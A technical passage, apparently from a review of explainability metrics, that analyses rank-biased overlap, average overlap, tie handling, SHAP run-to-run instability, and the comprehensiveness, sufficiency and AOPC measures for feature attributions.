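So by RBO, R is much closer to P than Q is, which matches the order from rank correlation and reverses the order from top-3 overlap. R is closer for every p between 0 and 1, because differences from P lower RBO by (1 − p)(1 + p/2) for Q and by the smaller amount (1 − p)p²/3 for R.

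Swapping adjacent features shows the emphasis on the top of the ranking more directly. If the features at positions j and j + 1 are swapped, only A_j changes. It falls by 1/j, so S falls by (1 − p)p^(j−1)/j. Swapping A and B at the top of P lowers the score from 1 to 0.80, while swapping D and E at the bottom lowers it only to about 0.974. Kendall's tau is 0.8 after either swap.

RBO can also be used to compare three or more methods. Tan and Clarke note that 1 minus the RBO score is a distance in the mathematical sense, so the distance between two rankings can't exceed the sum of their distances to any third ranking. P is 0.28 from Q and 0.043 from R, so Q and R can be at most 0.323 apart. In this example, their distance is exactly 0.323, which corresponds to a score of 0.677.

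RBO gives the same result whichever ranking comes first. It measures correctness only when one of the rankings is known to be right, as P is here. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) uses it this way to evaluate search engines. People compare the best answers to a question side by side, which yields one or more ideal rankings. An engine's score is the highest RBO between its ranking and any of these.

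### The lowest possible score

RBO is 0 only when two lists have nothing in common, so two complete rankings of the same features always have an RBO above 0. The full rankings contain the same features, and prefixes longer than half the list must also overlap. With five features, for example, any two sets of four share at least three, and any two sets of three share at least one.

Reversing P gives E, D, C, B, A. The reversed ranking's agreements with P are 0, 0, 1/3, 3/4 and 1, the lowest possible at every depth. Even so, S is 0.529 at p = 0.8. More than half of this comes from the p^N term, which is added for every pair of rankings, whatever their order.

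A score of 0.5 or 0.6 can therefore look like moderate agreement even when the two rankings are nearly opposite. Unlike tau and rho, RBO has no negative values, so we can't tell from a score whether two rankings are unrelated or opposite unless we know how unrelated rankings score.

The floor becomes unimportant in long lists. Reversing a list of 500 words leaves no overlap in the first 250 places, and at p = 0.9 greater depths have negligible weight. The floor matters most for tabular data, where models often have 5 to 20 features.

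### The chance level

The reader model gives the chance level of RBO without any difficult algebra. If one of the rankings is random, a reader who has seen d of the N features finds an average agreement of d/N, the chance level of top-k intersection, and one who has reached the end finds an agreement of 1. The average score is therefore the average number of features the reader sees, divided by N. They always see the first feature. They see the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on, so the average number they see is

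1 + p + p² + … + p^(N−1) = (1 − p^N)/(1 − p).

Dividing by N gives

chance level = (1 − p^N) / (N(1 − p)).

With five features and p = 0.8, the reader sees 3.36 features on average, and the chance level is 3.36/5 = 0.672. Q's score of 0.72 is barely above chance, while R's 0.957 is far above it.

Five features have only 120 possible orders, so we can score them all to see how unusual a given score is. Against P, 33 of them score 0.72 or more, so a random ranking has a 27.5% probability of matching P at least as well as Q does. Only three orders score at least as high as R: R itself, P, and P with its last two features swapped.

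The chance level of RBO falls sharply as the number of features grows. At p = 0.9, it is 0.75 for the seven features of the COMPAS data, 0.44 for the 20 features of the German loan data, and 0.02 for a review with 500 different words. A score of 0.6 would be below chance on the first dataset, moderately above it on the second and far above it on the third. Raw RBO values aren't comparable between datasets with different numbers of features, even at the same p.

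One remedy is to rescale the score to (S − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance level. Random rankings then average 0 and identical rankings score 1. On this scale, at p = 0.8, Q scores 0.15 and R scores 0.87.

### How the choice of p changes the reading

No single value of p is correct for all attributions. A smaller p concentrates the weight at the top of the ranking, while a larger p spreads it further down. As p approaches 0, only the first feature matters. The table shows scores against P on the running example for three values of p.

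| Ranking compared with P | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Q | 0.375 | 0.720 | 0.855 |
| Top two features swapped | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Bottom two features swapped | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Full reversal | 0.151 | 0.529 | 0.738 |
| Random ranking, on average | 0.388 | 0.672 | 0.819 |

Q's score rises from 0.375 at p = 0.5 to 0.855 at p = 0.9, although neither ranking has changed. The average score of a random ranking rises too, and Q is slightly below that average at p = 0.5 and slightly above it at the other two values. Without this comparison, a reader would probably call the agreement weak at p = 0.5 and strong at p = 0.9.

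At p = 0.5, Q scores below the random average but still does better than 87 of the 120 possible orders. The same 33 orders match or beat it. The average is high because 24 of the 120 orders put A first, and each of those scores above 0.77 at this p. Comparing a score only with the chance level can therefore mislead when p is small. It is safer to report the share of random rankings that do at least as well.

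One consideration in choosing p is how far down the list people will look. An average stopping depth of five to ten features implies a p between 0.8 and 0.9. Tan and Clarke call 0.9 a typical choice for search results.

The number of features also affects the score. Search lists are usually long enough that the weight on ranks past the end of the list is tiny, but with five features and p = 0.9, that weight is 0.59. Any two complete rankings then score between 0.738 and 1, which leaves a narrow range for comparing methods. A smaller p widens the range but lets the first feature dominate the score.

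*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* sets p = 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of features. Its datasets have between eight and 16 features, so p runs from 0.875 to about 0.94. Because N(1 − p) equals 1 under this rule, the chance level simplifies to 1 − p^N. This is 0.656 for eight features and 0.644 for 16, and it approaches 0.632 as N grows. Scores from datasets of different sizes therefore have nearly the same chance level, which makes them easier to compare.

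The disadvantage of the rule is that the emphasis on the top ranks weakens as the number of features grows. Swapping the top two features lowers the score by 1 − p, which is 1/N under this rule. With 16 features, putting the wrong feature first and the right one second lowers the score by only 0.06. A fixed, smaller p would be better for checking whether two explanations give an applicant the same main reason.

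### Average overlap

Average overlap is a simpler relative of RBO that gives every depth the same weight. Cheng and Deng (2025), in *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets*, define it for the first n places as

AO = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_n) / n.

In the running example with n = 5, average overlap is 0.70 for P and Q and 0.93 for P and R. The chance level when n covers all N features is (N + 1)/(2N), which is 0.6 here.

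Average overlap also gives somewhat more weight to the top of a ranking, because the first feature belongs to every prefix and the last feature belongs to only one. Swapping the top two features of P lowers average overlap by 0.2, and swapping the bottom two lowers it by 0.05, a ratio of four to one. For RBO the ratio is about eight to one at p = 0.8 and 32 to one at p = 0.5.

Average overlap's main weakness is that it still needs a cut-off, and each added depth reduces the weight of all the earlier ones. P and Q, for example, score 0.25 for n = 2, 0.5 for n = 3 and 0.7 for n = 5. In RBO, p fixes the weight of each depth in advance, so seeing more of the lists doesn't change how much the earlier places count. The fixed weights also make the bounds useful, because the first ten places of two endless lists determine most of the RBO score at p = 0.9, whereas they barely constrain the average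 overlap over the first million places.

Some papers use the name rank-biased overlap for average overlap. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) compares the rankings a system returns for the feminine and masculine forms of the same job title. Its RBO formula divides an unweighted sum of agreements by the depth and has no p, so it is average overlap. The paper gives 0.5 as the lowest possible score, reached when one list is the reverse of the other.

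That figure holds only for lists of two or three items. A reversed five-item list scores 0.42, and for long lists the score approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. The chance level for long lists is 0.5, so if a system's rankings for the two forms of a job title scored 0.5, they would be unrelated rather than opposite.

### Formulas and code without the tail term

The most common mistake in computing RBO for attributions is to stop the sum at the last feature and leave out the p^N term. Two identical rankings then score 1 − p^N (0.672 for five features at p = 0.8) instead of 1.

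This equals the chance level of the complete formula because N(1 − p) is 1 in this example, as it is for any number of features under the rule p = 1 − 1/N. A reported score of 0.672 could therefore mean perfect agreement in one paper and the average result of random ordering in another.

In search, where the practice originated, leaving out the tail of the infinite sum changes the score little. Tan and Clarke stop the sum at a fixed depth, and Clarke and colleagues continue it until the weights are close to zero. At p = 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the weight remains after 100 documents. But a ranking of five or ten features ends long before the weights become negligible.

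*GUDA* (2026), which ranks groups of training images by their influence on an image generator, omits the tail from the sum and states that the maximum is therefore 1 − p^N. With p = 0.9, this is about 0.815 for 16 artistic styles and 0.651 for its other dataset, which has ten groups. A perfect result on the smaller dataset would therefore score lower than a mediocre one on the larger. The formula in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* also omits the tail, stopping at the thirteenth and last place. With p = 0.8, identical rankings would score 0.945, although the paper describes a score of 1 as identical.

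*Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of how much the sources cited by AI search engines vary between runs, deliberately uses a truncated sum. It calls the result a conservative lower bound because any overlap further down could only raise the score. The bound is valid but lower than necessary, because items already found in both lists also count in every longer prefix. Webber and colleagues' lower bound includes that contribution. For identical five-item lists at p = 0.9, the truncated sum is 0.41 and their bound is 0.67.

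Dividing by 1 − p^N is a valid alternative to adding the tail. Kriebel (2024), in *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains*, derives this version for lists of known, finite length. It gives identical rankings a score of 1 and approaches average overlap as p approaches 1. For a given p and N, it orders pairs of rankings by similarity in the same way as S. Rescaling each score by the chance level for its own formula makes the two scores identical.

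The versions give noticeably different numbers for the same rankings, as the table shows for p = 0.8.

| Version | Identical | P and R | P and Q | Random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to N, no tail | 0.672 | 0.630 | 0.392 | 0.345 |
| Sum divided by 1 − p^N | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.584 | 0.513 |
| Lower bound for endless lists | 0.861 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.533 |
| Sum plus p^N (S) | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.720 | 0.672 |

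Correct software can also give the wrong number if the user picks the wrong output. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that returns two values for RBO, named "score" and "upper". "Score" is the lower bound, which allows for the possibility that the lists continue but might have nothing else in common. Complete rankings of the same features don't continue, so "upper" is the value that equals S. On identical five-feature rankings at p = 0.8, "score" would be 0.861 and "upper" would be 1.

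Comparing a complete ranking with itself catches most of these problems. If the result is below 1, the code has left out the tail or returned a lower bound. Average overlap also gives 1, so detecting it requires a second test that compares P with the version that has its top two features swapped. At p = 0.5, S is 0.5, while average overlap is 0.8 for any p.

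## Rank-biased overlap applied to attribution methods

RBO compares rankings, but attribution methods produce scores, so evaluators have to decide how to convert the scores into rankings. The treatment of signs, the order of tied features and the length of the list can each change the RBO value considerably.

### Signed and absolute scores

Suppose feature A in the running example lowered the output instead of raising it, so the five scores were −0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Sorting by absolute value gives the order A, B, C, D, E, while sorting by signed value gives B, C, D, E, A. At p = 0.8, the RBO between these orders is 0.652, slightly below the average of 0.672 for random rankings, so the two orders look unrelated even though both come from the same explanation.

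Ranking features by absolute value is suited to finding which mattered most, and ranking by signed value to finding which most supported the output. Either works if both methods follow the same rule. Signed rankings are a problem when one method has no negative scores, because the other method's strongest negative features are ranked last. With absolute values, two methods that give feature A scores of 0.40 and −0.40 can still have an RBO of 1, so sign agreement is worth reporting too.

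### Features tied at zero

Sparse explanations contain many exact ties. LIME leaves every feature beyond its cap at zero. In a test on a heart-rhythm dataset in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, each SHAP explanation had ten non-zero scores and 268 zeros. If the code sorts tied features by column order, both rankings list them in the same order, which creates agreement that isn't in the scores. Corsi and Urbano found this inflation in search results when software broke ties by document ID.

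They describe three ways to include ties in RBO itself. Suppose a group of tied features occupies places t to b. At a depth d inside the group, the prefix includes only d − t + 1 of the group's b − t + 1 places, so each tied feature has a share of (d − t + 1)/(b − t + 1) in the prefix. Features above the group have a share of 1, and those below it have a share of 0. Let u and v be a feature's shares in the two rankings.

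- The w-variant, which Webber and colleagues proposed, treats tied features as equal. The whole group enters the prefix at its first place, and agreement is twice the number of shared features divided by the combined size of the two prefixes.
- The a-variant treats the true order as unknown. Agreement is Σuv / d, which equals the average over every possible way of breaking the ties.
- The b-variant also treats the order as unknown, but corrects for the information lost. Agreement is Σuv / √(Σu² × Σv²), so a ranking always scores 1 against itself.

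Suppose L is a LIME explanation capped at two features, which ranks A first and B second and leaves C, D and E tied. Let P rank the same features in the order A, B, C, D, E. The two rankings agree fully at depths 1 and 2. At depth 3, C has a share of 1 in P and 1/3 in L, so the a-variant gives an agreement of (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3 = 0.78. The b-variant gives 0.88. The w-variant gives 2 × 3/(3 + 5) = 0.75, because L's prefix contains all five features.

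The first two columns of the table give the resulting scores at p = 0.8. The third column uses p = 0.9 and a harder case, in which two explanations of a 20-feature model each give non-zero scores to two features, and the two pairs of features don't overlap.

| Treatment of ties | L and P | L and itself | No shared non-zero feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column order | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
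| w-variant | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.81 |
| a-variant | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.41 |
| b-variant | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.58 |

The ties hardly matter in the first case, since they are at the bottom of a short list, but they determine the result in the third. There, the two explanations have nothing in common except the features they leave out, yet the w-variant gives 0.81, while the a-variant gives 0.41, close to the chance level of 0.44.

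Corsi and Urbano recommend the w-variant when tied items really are equal and either of the other two variants when their order is unknown. The features left out by LIME's cap seem to fit the second case, because they may still have some influence. The a-variant is probably the safest choice for sparse explanations, since shared zeros don't inflate it much. But its maximum is below 1, so studies should also report each ranking's score against itself.

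How often the treatment of ties matters depends on the data. Corsi and Urbano found that it changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons across 9,256 pairs of search rankings with ties. In artificial rankings with over half the items tied, it changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 70% of comparisons.

### Full rankings and rankings cut at k

Many studies compute RBO on only the top few features. This brings back the boundary problem of top-k overlap, because the extrapolated score is calculated as if the agreement at depth k continued at every greater depth.

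In the running example, R is closer to P than Q is at every p when the rankings are complete. If all three rankings are cut after three places, the extrapolated scores reverse this order for any p above about 0.84. R shares two of P's top three features, so extrapolation assumes an agreement of 2/3 at every later depth. For Q, which shares all three, it assumes an agreement of 1. At p = 0.9, the extrapolated scores are 0.73 for R and 0.855 for Q.

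Complete rankings avoid the problem. If only the top k features are available, a smaller p reduces the influence of the assumption about the places below the cut. At p = 0.5 and k = 5, those places have a combined weight of 3%.

### How much SHAP rankings change between runs

SHAP has to fill in values for absent features, and it often takes them from a small background sample of the training data. A different sample gives different scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how much the feature ranking changes when the model and the input stay the same.

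The researchers trained five types of model, from a decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They used four datasets: Diabetes, German Credit, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, which concerns borrowers who fall seriously behind on payments. For every person in a test set, they ran SHAP five times, each time with a new background of 100 rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. For each pair, they measured the straight-line distance between the two attribution vectors, the top-3 Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard similarity), and 1 minus RBO with p = 1 − 1/N. They ranked features by the absolute values of their scores.

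The threshold for a large distance came from a null model, which generates random explanations with a chosen amount of variation. Each null model has adjustable settings, and the threshold was the lowest average distance over a range of those settings.

For the distance between vectors, the null model uses a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total T at random among N features. On average, r dominant features receive a share ρ of the total, and a parameter κ controls how closely each draw keeps to that average. The mean squared distance between two draws is

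2T²/(κ + 1) × [1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(N − r)].

The researchers set T to 0.4 for all datasets, r to a third of the number of features (rounded down), ρ between 0.6 and 0.8, and κ between 5 and 15. For Give Me Some Credit, which has ten features, the threshold is then about 0.125.

For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which starts from a central order and shuffles it. The probability of a ranking is proportional to q^m, where m is the number of feature pairs whose order is reversed from the central order. At q = 0 the ranking always matches the central order, and as q approaches 1 all orders become equally likely. They tried q = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

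Between runs with different backgrounds, the distance between vectors almost never exceeded its threshold, but the top-3 Jaccard distance often did. On Give Me Some Credit, the Jaccard distance exceeded its threshold in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the background rows. 1 minus RBO exceeded its threshold more often than the vector distance but less often than the Jaccard distance. With randomly chosen rows, it exceeded the threshold in 23% to 42% of comparisons for the decision tree and the two neural networks.

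The researchers conclude that distances between vectors make explanations look stable when they are not. The rankings certainly changed, but how much the measures differ depends heavily on the thresholds.

### What the null models establish

The threshold for vectors may be too high for some datasets. Only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit had serious payment problems, so many predictions are probably close to the average and leave little to attribute. If the absolute scores in each of two explanations add up to 0.05, the vectors can't be more than 0.10 apart, even if they are exact opposites, so a threshold of 0.125 could never detect a difference between them. Scaling the threshold T to each prediction would make the test fairer.

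The top-3 threshold has the opposite problem. For German Credit it was 0.298, but the Jaccard distance between two sets of three features can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Any change in the top three therefore exceeds the threshold, so the reported percentages are just how often the set changed.

Rankings drawn from the null model also exceed this threshold, and more often than most of the real rankings do. In a Mallows model, the probability that a given set of three features ranks in the top three is proportional to q^(s−6), where s is the sum of their places in the central order. At q = 0.3, the top three features in the central order remain the top three 62% of the time. Two independent rankings have different top-3 sets about 57% of the time and different first features about 46% of the time. The table compares these rates with SHAP's rates for FT-Transformer with randomly chosen backgrounds.

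| Dataset | Rows | Features | Top-3 set differs | First feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 6% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 43% |
| Null model, q = 0.3 | – | – | 57% | 46% |

SHAP was therefore more stable than the least variable null model on all four datasets, though only slightly on Give Me Some Credit. The researchers chose values of q around 0.4 to match the variability they observed, so the null model is not independent of the results. It can show which datasets are more variable, but not whether the variability is surprising.

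The raw frequencies are more informative. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs gave different main reasons for the same prediction 43% of the time. For 68% of the people, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. A lender that ran SHAP once and sent out the result would often be giving a main reason that depended on random sampling.

The choice of p makes RBO less sensitive to changes at the top of the ranking. With ten features, p is 0.9 and random rankings have an average RBO of 0.65. Rankings drawn from the Mallows model at q = 0.3 average about 0.88, so an explanation counts as unstable only if its RBO falls below that. Swapping the top two features lowers RBO only to 0.90, so this test can miss a change in the most important feature.

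### Why stable runs can still be wrong

Top-3 sets differ less often when SHAP uses more background rows. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons with different top-3 sets fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to zero when the background was the entire training set. For the neural networks on German Credit, it stayed between 9% and 13% even then, with every method of choosing rows except K-Means. SHAP also samples which combinations of features to test, and with 16 features it tried at most 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations.

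One run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit, with only 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

Summarising the training data with K-Means takes less computation and also gives consistent results. K-Means groups similar rows, and the 100 cluster centres are used as the background. The centres are much the same each time, so the explanations are too, but they can differ greatly from explanations that use the full training set. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the set of top-3 features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, 6% with random rows, and 16% with CTE, a method that selects a representative subset of rows.

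High agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that the explanation is close to the intended one. The K-Means result isn't necessarily wrong, however, because SHAP compares an input with its background, and using cluster centres as the background changes the comparison. The researchers make this point and describe the gap as a divergence from a reference. The decision tree results are the clearest evidence, because some neural networks produced slightly different outputs in the sampled and full-background calculations.

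On the two small datasets, retraining each model with different random seeds while keeping the SHAP settings fixed generally changed the explanations more than a new background did. On the two large datasets, changing the background had the larger effect. Someone with a small dataset would therefore gain less from a larger background.

Explanations generally varied more for predictions near 50%, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit they varied more when the predicted probability was above 90% or below 10%. One German Credit applicant had a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs gave the same top-3 set, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

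### Two explainers for the same forest

Another difficulty in comparing different methods with RBO is translating a score into a statement about features. In *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020) compared two methods for explaining a random forest that predicts how long database queries take. TreeInterpreter follows an input down each decision tree and credits each change in the prediction to the feature used at that branch. SHAP's TreeExplainer averages over many orders of features instead of following one path.

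The median RBO was 0.77 for all features, 0.65 for the top five and 0.61 for the top three. Sharma and colleagues interpret the last figure to mean that, for more than half of the queries, the methods shared only one of their top three features.

The median of 0.61 doesn't imply this, because it is compatible with most queries having two or three shared features. The paper doesn't state p, but 0.61 is the average overlap when the methods agree on the first feature and on neither of the others, since (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61. If the paper did weight all depths equally, every higher score requires at least two shared features, while lower scores are possible with any number. For example, the orders A, B, C and B, C, A share all three features, but their average overlap is (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 0.5. The size of the top-3 intersection would have directly measured how many features the methods share.

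Sharma and colleagues compared the explainers by changing one database setting at a time and checking which feature's attribution changed most. TreeInterpreter identified the changed setting 82% of the time, compared with 61% for SHAP, and was about 60 times faster. The test assumes that the changed feature should also have the largest change in attribution. That seems reasonable, but it may penalise SHAP when features interact, since changing one feature can then alter the contributions of others.

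### Logic-based scores compared with SHAP

Some researchers have used low RBO values to argue that SHAP is misleading. They define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that has no unnecessary features.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example in which SHAP conflicts with this definition. A model has two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ is 0 and 1.5 when x₂ is 1. In the case being explained, both inputs are 1, so the output is 1, and the value of x₁ alone guarantees it.

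SHAP, however, gives x₁ a score of 0. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Fixing x₁ first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and fixing x₁ afterwards lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The two effects of x₁ cancel, and SHAP gives x₂ a score of 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but giving a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The scores are then 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

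Whether this makes SHAP wrong depends on the question. The logical score measures what guarantees the prediction, while SHAP measures what changes the expected output. Setting x₂ to 1 does raise the expected output when x₁ is unknown. But a SHAP score of 0 for x₁ doesn't mean that changing x₁ would make no difference.

Létoffé and colleagues computed RBO between SHAP and nuSHAP, their tool for approximating the logical scores, to see how often the two disagree in practice. The mean was 0.84 on the iris flower dataset, 0.70 or less on the other tabular datasets, and 0.00 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They conclude there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools.

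That conclusion is too strong. They used p = 0.5 and stopped at depth 5, and their highest scores match a sum without the tail term. Such a sum has a maximum of 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97, and random rankings of N features average about 1.78/N. Iris has four features, so its sum stops at depth 4, which gives a maximum of 0.94 and a chance level of 0.41. A mean of 0.84 is therefore strong agreement. On Spambase, a spam dataset with 57 features, the mean was about 0.41, far above the chance level of 0.03.

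The RBO of 0 on MNIST may reflect the near-miss problem that Kamath and colleagues found in images. At these settings, RBO is 0 whenever the two maps have none of their top five pixels (out of 784) in common, even if both highlight the same pen stroke.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, used the same p and depth to test another logical score, called AxFi. It starts from the smallest sets of features that could change the prediction if their values changed. It weights each set by how many altered inputs change the prediction, then divides that weight equally among the set's features. In one of their examples, the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have weights of 1, 4 and 2. Feature 3 gets half of 4 and half of 2, which is 3 in total. Dividing by the number of sets gives it a score of 1, compared with 5/6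 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2.

AxFi scores are never negative, so the treatment of SHAP's signs matters a great deal. The table shows mean RBO between AxFi and SHAP on six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | SHAP ranked by signed value | SHAP ranked by absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| COMPAS | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Recidivism | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Adult | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Boston House Prices | 0.49 | 0.38 |
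| Vehicle | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The absolute ranking is the fairer comparison, and it roughly doubles the agreement on the first three datasets. Recidivism has 15 features, so the chance level is 0.12, and a mean of 0.56 is well above that.

Logical scores can also disagree with each other. Huang and colleagues included WFFA, an earlier score that counts how many of the smallest sufficient sets contain a feature, giving more weight to smaller sets. On Vehicle, the mean RBO between AxFi and WFFA was 0.18, lower than between AxFi and SHAP. A low RBO between SHAP and one logical score is therefore weak evidence that SHAP in particular is wrong.

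A small p makes the result depend almost entirely on the first two places. Huang and colleagues chose p = 0.5 because most people are interested in the top features. At these settings, two rankings with the same top four features can score anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. For one person in the Recidivism data, AxFi, WFFA and SHAP all had the same top four features, in different orders. Someone who reads four or five features as a group would regard these explanations as nearly the same.

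### Stability under small changes to a text

The similarity measure can also determine whether an explanation method appears robust. In a typical test on text, a program attacks an explanation by replacing words with close synonyms while keeping the model's output the same. The attack succeeds if the similarity between the explanations before and after falls below a threshold. Burger (2025) argues in *Quantifying True Robustness* that the usual measures exaggerate the instability of methods such as LIME because they treat a synonym as a completely different word.

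In one of Burger's examples, a patient describes feeling "really sick", being "worried" and having a rash. The altered version changes "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". Each explanation ranks seven words.

| Place | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
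| 7 | over | real |

The Jaccard similarity is 0.40, since four of the ten different words are in both lists. Extrapolated RBO is 0.39 at p = 0.5, 0.48 at p = 0.7 and 0.54 at p = 0.9. If the threshold were 0.5, the explanation would be stable only at p = 0.9.

Burger also reports a Kendall score of 0, but the formula counts only the positions where the two lists have different words, so it is closer to Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement than to Kendall's tau. The ordinary tau for the four shared words is much higher, at 0.67, because only "rash" and "body" have changed order.

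Burger solves this by giving each replaced word partial credit for its similarity to the original, as measured by a numerical model of word meanings. This raises the Jaccard similarity from 0.40 to 0.64 and RBO at p = 0.9 from 0.54 to 0.85. The RBO increase is about what we would expect, since treating every synonym as the same word gives 0.86.

Burger's weighted RBO of 0.88 at p = 0.5 is harder to explain. The two lists start with different words, "rash" and "body", so ordinary RBO at this p couldn't exceed 0.5 even if the lists agreed perfectly at every other depth. The weighting must therefore do more than match synonyms, and its scores are not directly comparable with ordinary RBO scores.

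It also isn't clear that synonyms should always count as a match. A model may respond differently to "sick" and "sickly" even if its final prediction stays the same, and a faithful explanation would then have to change. Low similarity can come from an unstable explainer or a real change in how the model uses the text, and no similarity measure can distinguish the two.

LIME's scores also vary between runs on the same text, so the comparison needs a baseline from repeated runs. If two runs on the unchanged text have an RBO of 0.85, an RBO of 0.80 after replacing three words is weak evidence of fragility.

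## Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the area over the perturbation curve

RBO compares two rankings without running the model, so it can't show whether either ranking reflects what the model does. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a ranking on the model. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score for its predicted class when we remove the top-ranked features, and sufficiency is the drop when we keep only those features. A good ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses what it relied on, and low sufficiency, because the top-ranked features alone support nearly the same score. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a low score means that the features are sufficient.

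Both measures depend on the number of features removed or kept, just as top-k overlap depends on k. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) reduces this dependence by averaging the drop over several depths.

### Removing image regions in ranked order

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used AOPC to compare heatmaps, which show how important each part of an image was to a classifier's output. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their heatmap values. They replaced the pixels in the top-ranked square with random values, then those in the second, and so on, running the classifier after each replacement. The perturbation curve plots the classifier's score against the number of squares replaced.

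Let f(x) be the score for the original image, x_k the image after k replacements, and L the number of replacements. Then

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ [f(x) − f(x_k)], summed over k = 0 to L,

and the reported figure is the average over all images. This is the average height of the gap between the starting score and the curve. A ranking that puts the most important squares first makes the curve fall early, which gives a large area. The term for k = 0 is always zero, because nothing has changed yet, so dividing by L + 1 instead of L makes the result slightly smaller.

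Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares in each photograph, or 15.7% of its area, with random values, and repeated this ten times with different values. They used 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets. Replacing that much of a photograph may lower the score regardless of the order, so they also measured AOPC for squares replaced in random order and reported each method's result relative to that baseline.

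Samek and colleagues compared gradients, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons so that the total stays the same at each layer. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, gradients did worse than random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which was trained on a different collection, making its gradients less reliable on SUN397. Sebastian Bach, a co-author, had also led the development of LRP, but the test does not use LRP's rule for dividing the score.

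### The ERASER formulas

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, adapted the idea to text. Their benchmark has seven datasets, including film reviews, fact-checking and reading comprehension, and people have marked the words or sentences that support each answer. Let s(x) be the model's probability for the class it predicts on text x, and let r be a rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without r)

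sufficiency = s(x) − s(r alone).

Both scores use the same class throughout, even if the model would predict another one from the shortened text. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale makes the model more confident in that class, and sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident in it with the rationale alone than with the whole text.

An attribution method gives every word a score, so evaluators first have to cut its ranking to a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues describe a simple rule, which is to take as many of the top words as people marked on average in that dataset. They also define an averaged version that avoids relying on a single cut. It uses five bins, which contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). Percentages make texts of different lengths comparable. If r_k is the rationale for bin k and B is the number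 of bins, then

AOPC comprehensiveness = (1/(B + 1)) Σ [s(x) − s(x without r_k)], summed over k = 0 to B.

With five bins, the divisor is six because the sum also includes a zero bin, in which the rationale is empty. Removing an empty rationale leaves the input unchanged, so the zero bin adds zero to the comprehensiveness sum.

DeYoung and colleagues define AOPC sufficiency "analogously", and there the zero bin matters. With an empty rationale, the model receives an empty text, so the zero-bin term equals the drop when everything is removed. A programmer who copies the zero from comprehensiveness will get a lower sufficiency score.

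Software packages differ on this point. The Python library ferret, which evaluates explanations of text models, has no zero bin and takes a plain average over the bins. Another Python library, beexai, also divides its sufficiency total by the number of bins rather than by that number plus one, although the curve it plots starts with no features kept.

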